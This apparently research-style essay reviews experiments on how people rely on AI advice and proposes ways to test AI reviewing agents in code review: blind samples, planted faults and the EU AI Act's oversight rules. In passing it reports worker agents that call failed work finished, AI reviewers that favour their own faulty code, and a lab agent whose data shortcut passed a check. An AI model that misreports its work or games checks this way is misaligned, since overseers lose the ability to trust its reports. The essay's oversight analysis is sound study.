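Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether an AI label changes people's decisions. They analysed valid responses from 79 of the 111 master's students they recruited and from all 14 professionals. For each of four real security flaws in Java programs, participants chose between a patch by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did not know that either patch was written by AI.

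After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one patch and an AI the other. Half the time they attributed the chosen patch to the AI, and half the time to the person. Participants could then switch, and did so in 32 of 186 cases (17%) when they were told an AI had written their choice, and in 12 of 186 (6%) when they were told a person had.

The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases under each label, but with only 14 of them, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The main statistical test also treated each participant's four decisions as independent, which probably made the overall result look more certain than it was. In more than 70% of their explanations, participants did not comment on who had written the patches.

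The researchers had checked that both patches in every pair fixed the flaw and kept the program working, so neither choice was wrong and the experiment measured preference rather than the ability to find faults. Someone who rejects a sound patch because of its label is more cautious but no better at catching bad patches.

An authorship label also differs from an endorsement in that it contains no judgement of whether the code works. In these two experiments, AI labels made people look longer or, among the students, abandon their choice more often. An assessor agent's approval would more plausibly have the opposite effect. An overseer who sees both "written by AI" and "approved by AI" might become more careful, less careful or neither, and the label experiments don't show which.

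Before choosing, all participants in the patch experiment also learned that both patches compiled and passed the relevant tests, which is closer to an endorsement. Professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for students, and paid more attention to whether the code was easy to understand. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because of the earlier checks. But the experiment had no group that wasn't told about the checks, so it can't show what professionals would have looked for without that information.

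### The missing trial

Code review also seems to lack trials that randomly vary whether people see an AI's approval and count the faults they catch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still called for controlled studies of automation bias among people who review AI-written code, and for research on whether evidence such as AI-to-AI review improves their work.

In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they were concerned that over-reliance on AI would make reviews shallower. 56% said they dismiss or flag inaccurate AI comments in front of their colleagues, and 51% said they endorse accurate ones. These answers show that developers think about the problem, but they don't measure how many faults developers miss.

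Yang and colleagues describe the nearest experiment, a controlled study of expert developers. AI-written reviews changed where the experts looked in the code. The experts found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, took just as long, and felt no more confident. If AI-written comments mainly draw people towards the lines they mention, reviewers could still miss a serious fault elsewhere. An approval without comments gives the overseer no particular lines to examine, so it could affect attention quite differently.

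## How to present and test AI endorsements

Teams that use a reviewing agent can decide how it should work without waiting for that trial. They have already made several choices, often by accepting a product's default settings, about what the agent knows about the worker agent, what goes into its report, when the overseer sees the report, and what anyone checks afterwards. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from experiments in which a single machine gave advice, so applying it to endorsements takes some inference.

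### What the assessor agent knows about the worker agent

An assessor agent needs the original request, the code and a way to run it. A team could also give it the worker agent's name, track record and account of its work, but each of these may lead the assessor to check less. In Chen's escape-room games, the more capable models checked much less when the team had a clean record. No published experiment seems to have varied what an assessor knows about a worker's record and then counted the faults it approved, so this result is only a reason for caution.

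When an assessor agent bases its approval partly on the other agent's track record, an overseer who has already seen that record ends up counting it twice. It is safer to show the record to the overseer and withhold it from the assessor until the assessor has reached a verdict.

Withholding a worker agent's record has a drawback, because the record can show where to look for mistakes, as it did for GPT-5.1 after a teammate failed once. A team could keep some of this benefit by sharing the kinds of mistake the agent tends to make, such as mishandling time zones, without an overall reliability score.

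Starting a fresh conversation and using a different model as the reviewer are probably better precautions than hiding the author's name. The name hardly affected ratings in Khullar and colleagues' study, and hiding it didn't stop Cuadron and Gupta's GPT reviewers from favouring their own faulty code. The reviewer should also run the tests itself, since worker agents sometimes report failed work as finished.

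### What the report contains

Evidence is most useful to an overseer when checking it takes less effort than redoing the work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was true. This may be why DeepMind's raters did better with quotations than with verdicts when the AI was wrong. For a code change, the equivalent of a quotation would be a short test that the overseer can rerun, with the input and the expected result, rather than a long argument that the code is sound, which could take longer to check than the code itself.

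Showing more of a machine's reasoning can help people without making them better at spotting its mistakes. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle, which made its errors visible. If it had failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its calculation.

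About half of the students also saw a confidence label. The students knew that "highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Little of the reasoning | 86% | 72% |
| Much more of the reasoning | 91% | 73% |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% |

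With the fuller display, people accepted correct advice more often, decided about a second faster and trusted the adviser more. But they didn't reject wrong advice any more often, even though the display now showed the mistake. An overseer who gets a detailed account of a review might likewise approve sound changes faster and still miss the same faults.

Students who saw confidence labels did no better or worse overall than those who didn't. The labels did change where students were careful, and they caught fewer of the errors in highly confident advice. This was fairly sensible, because they still missed only about 2 of the 5 errors in 50 highly confident recommendations, compared with about 5 of the 20 errors in 50 less confident ones. But Tatasciore and colleagues had made the labels accurate. An overseer couldn't safely use confidence this way with a model like the one in Xu and colleagues'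 study, whose confidence hardly tracked its accuracy.

A fixed error rate, measured in advance, does not depend on the model's own confidence. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach with 70 people who looked for mines in sonar images. An aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. It was right on 83% of the images at both settings, but its false-alarm rate on mine-free images was 12% at one setting and 24% at the other. The experimenters told one group the false-alarm rate before each block of images.

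The informed group trusted the aid more and was about equally ready to report a mine at both settings, while the uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms. But the informed group was no better at telling mines from other objects. At the higher false-alarm setting, participants were worse at this than when they worked without the aid later in the session.

The experimenters gave an exact figure for false alarms but said only that the aid might detect more or fewer mines. The detection rate matters more to an overseer, because an approval is like an image in which the aid marked nothing. Based on the published counts, 20% of unmarked images contained a mine at the low false-alarm setting and 12% at the high one. A useful label beside an approval might therefore read, "In tests, this reviewer approved 30 of 100 faulty changes." Knocton and colleagues'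 results suggest that such a label would affect how much people rely on the reviewer more than how well they spot its mistakes. The team would also have to remeasure the rate whenever the model or the kind of work changed.

Assessor agents can report doubts as well as verdicts. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task along with the draft it produced. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not add mental effort. Participants thought "what if" questions helped them more, but those worked less well. Asking both kinds may have been worse than asking about assumptions alone.

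A reviewing agent could list the assumptions behind its approval, such as "No customer has more than one account." The overseer may know at once that this is false. But Ghosh and colleagues had people think about the assumptions for themselves, and a ready-made list might only make the approval look thorough.

That risk is real when the list comes from the model that made the mistake. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each, about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. One group also received six questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

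The group with the checking questions was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, so neither did better than accepting GPT-4's answer. Specialists later looked at the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of its suggestions would have pointed a non-expert towards the right answer. A checklist written from the project's requirements, or by a different model, would at least not start from the same misunderstanding.

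### Who made the judgement

Overseers can learn how reliable an agent is only if they know which judgements are its own. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) showed what can happen when people don't know this. In two studies with 675 people in total, a "selector" could send each of two candidates a question and read the reply, and could then give 10 points to one of them. The points tripled, and the chosen candidate returned as many as it had decided to. Players then saw the results and moved on to new partners.

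In the first study, some groups contained only people, while in others half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. Nobody knew about the bots. They returned 19.1 of the 30 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the people in the same groups. The bots' messages were also more than twice as long, so an attentive selector could have learned to recognise them.

Selectors still chose people about as often as bots. They chose the worse candidate in 43% of rounds, compared with 32% in the all-human groups. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because two human candidates are more likely to offer the same amount, in which case neither choice counts as worse. The selectors' expectations show a clearer error, which was to credit people with the bots' generosity. By the last round, they expected 13.7 points from human candidates, who actually returned 9.7.

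In the second study, everyone knew that some candidates might be bots, but only half of the groups saw which ones. The labels made selectors less likely to choose bots at first. Selectors chose people 59% of the time in the first two rounds, but 42% in the last five. Selectors in the labelled groups lost an average of 2.7 points per round through poor choices, compared with 3.9 in the unlabelled groups. Their expectations of the bots became much more accurate, but they still expected too much from people.

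No candidate in this game vouched for another, so the result applies to endorsements only by analogy. If a product posts its coding agent's work and its reviewing agent's verdicts under one name, overseers may credit one agent with the other's record. Separate names would let them track each agent's record separately. Selectors in Jiang and colleagues' game saw after every round what each candidate would have returned, and they still took several rounds to learn from the labels. An overseer may not discover a fault the reviewing agent missed for months, so a name will help little unless overseers regularly see how that agent's work or verdicts turned out.

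### When the overseer sees the report

An assessment can shape how people read everything that comes after it. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI's summary of customer reviews influenced people's opinion of a product more when they saw the summary before the reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. Moving "approved" from the top of the page to the bottom would take a software team almost no effort, though overseers could still scroll down to it first.

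A stronger measure is cognitive forcing, which interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three versions: people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The button version is much like the second opinions on request that Lu and colleagues tested.

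The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary version, its suggestion and an explanation appeared at once.

| Picking the ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
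| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance considerably, but people still did much worse on these meals than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy was no better than in the ordinary version, so people must have lost about as much by rejecting correct suggestions as they gained by rejecting wrong ones. That trade-off could still be worthwhile in code review, where missed faults usually do more harm than false alarms.

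The three versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the study doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. People found the forcing versions more complex, and those who enjoy effortful thinking tended to benefit more. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of the recommendations, particularly among participants who least enjoyed effortful thinking.

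A later study, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), looked more closely at what happens after people give their own answer. It asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely defendants were to be guilty. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI system gave the wrong assessment. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other judged it afterwards.

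On that last case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. The first group then saw the assessment on the next screen and could confirm or change it. Most of the benefit of thinking independently disappeared, and only 43.2% of their final verdicts were right. That was not significantly different from the other group, in which 34.2% were right when given the same choice.

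Only 25 of the 150 people adopted the wrong assessment outright, and many of the rest seem to have shifted to "medium" probability. This resembles the results of *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. In their final estimates, the experts gave about equal weight to their own first estimate and the AI's advice, whether or not the advice would improve the estimate.

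However, people who judged first did worse when the AI was right. On the two cases where it was, 35.1% of them judged both correctly, compared with 63.2% of those who had already seen its assessment. A second, preregistered experiment with 260 people and clearer evidence again found that seeing a wrong assessment first pulled people's own judgements towards it. When the testimony pointed to innocence, for instance, people who saw the wrong assessment first put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who judged first.

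Recchia and colleagues' freelancers stated an initial probability before they saw GPT-4's answer, then did online research afterwards. The research made them more confident in the answer on average, even when it was wrong. Several took finding nothing that contradicted the answer as support for it. Nobody did the research before seeing the answer, so the experiment can't show how much the order contributed.

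If a team asks overseers for their own judgement first, it should therefore keep a record of that judgement. If an overseer marks a change as faulty and then withdraws the objection after seeing the approval, the team could require a reason or have a colleague look at the change. These arrangements are untested, but they follow from where Agudo and colleagues found the loss. Requiring a full independent judgement on every change would use up the time the reviewing agent was supposed to save, so most teams could require one only for risky changes and a random sample of the others.

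### Checking a blind sample

The random sample can also show how much faulty work the assessor agent approves. Someone picks approved changes at random, mixes them with unapproved ones, and removes the approvals so that the checker can't guess which are which. The checker then examines each change thoroughly. If the checker could see the agent's verdicts, they could influence the judgements meant to test them.

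Suppose a share p of approved changes is faulty and the checker examines n of them. The chance of finding no faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean sample is the upper 95% bound. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

A hundred clean checks therefore support a bound of about 3%, but the work may still contain faults. In the invented example, where 3.4% of approved changes are faulty, a sample of 100 would still be clean about 3% of the time. If the checker found 3 faults in 100 checks, the bound would rise to about 7.6%.

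The formula also holds only if the checker finds every fault. If the checker finds only 80%, the bound after 100 clean checks is about 3.7%. The sample also has to be random and come from one kind of work, because a hundred clean typo fixes provide no bound for changes to the payment system.

The main drawback is the time required. A bound of 1% takes about 300 clean checks and a bound of 0.1% about 3,000, so confirming that agents have improved takes more work as they get better. At half an hour each, 300 checks would take 150 hours. A bank may be able to do that once a quarter, but a small open-source project may not be able to do it at all.

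### Planting faults

To measure the assessor agent's false pass rate, the team needs to test it with known faults. A blind sample of approved work isn't enough, because it leaves out the faults the agent rejected. The team can insert faults into otherwise sound changes, send these to the agent along with ordinary work, and count how many of the faulty changes it approves. Those then go into the overseer's usual queue, so the team can also measure the overseer's catch rate.

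For example, suppose a team plants 60 faults. The assessor agent approves 20 of them, a false pass rate of 33%, and the overseer catches 12 of those 20, a catch rate of 60%. So 8 of the 60 faults get past both. If the overseer catches 80% of faults without an assessor agent, 12 of the 60 would get through, and the break-even catch rate is 40%. The arrangement therefore seems to help. But with only 20 faults reaching the overseer, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39%, just below break-even, to 78%, so the team should plant more faults before relying on the result.

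The same method could supply the experiment that code review lacks. Each time the assessor agent approves a planted fault, the team would randomly decide whether to show the overseer that approval. The difference in catch rates between the two groups would estimate the effect of the endorsement. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 60% takes about 80 faults in each group. If the assessor agent wrongly approves a third of planted faults, the team would have to plant about 480 to get the 160 it needs. That is too many for one small team but feasible for a large company or several teams together.

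Planted faults are informative only if they resemble real ones. Absurd errors, like some in the translation study by Zouhar and colleagues, make checkers look better than they are. Bugs from the project's history, put back into similar code, should be more realistic, provided the models have not already seen the fix. Overseers who know a test is under way may read more carefully than usual, so a low, steady rate of planted faults throughout the year is more informative than an announced week of testing. The system that merges changes must keep a list of the planted faults and block any that an overseer approves.

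### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The article mostly doesn't cover ordinary code review. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the system's output.

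The Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Which date applies to a company depends on what became of that proposal, so companies should check the current consolidated text.

A company could make its overseers aware of automation bias, and they might still catch few of an AI's errors. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI that gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. They misclassified 35% of the patterns of that type, or 32% if they had read a warning that the AI could err. People who had no AI misclassified 4%. The warning helped more once the AI was gone, when those who had read it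 misclassified 15% of the same type of pattern and those who had not misclassified 24%. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

### Is a person at the end enough?

The broader objection is that a person who approves finished work may not be overseeing it at all. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that adding a person to the process does not make an AI agent accountable. They say real oversight requires knowing enough about what the system can do, observing enough of what it did, having meaningful control over it, and being able to intervene in time. Products tend to offer a way to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the knowledge and observation people need to decide when to press it. The person then takes the blame for failures they had no realistic way to prevent.

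Their best example comes from a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used one fly's data for the whole group, when it should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had produced the figures.

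Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages totaling over 7,000 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. An assessor agent could read all the messages and report on them, but the overseer would then depend on that agent's account.

The best reply is that whether a particular overseer provides real oversight is partly a factual question, which a team can test. If the overseer catches most planted faults, has time to look for them and has the authority to stop a release, then their approval is a real check. If they catch few, the objection is right about that overseer, regardless of their formal role. This reply fits Passi and Singh's own recommendations that organisations give overseers time, training and authority, and that developers make it easy to trace each part of an output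 back to the steps that produced it.

The tests have to cover methods as well as results. A blind checker who compared the fruit-fly figures with the expected range would have passed them, but running the same code on a second group of flies would probably have exposed the error. Teams could plant shortcuts of this kind alongside ordinary bugs. A test at the end can't prevent harm that an agent does while working, such as deleting files or sending private data to an outside service, so teams also have to restrict the worker agent's permissions before it starts.
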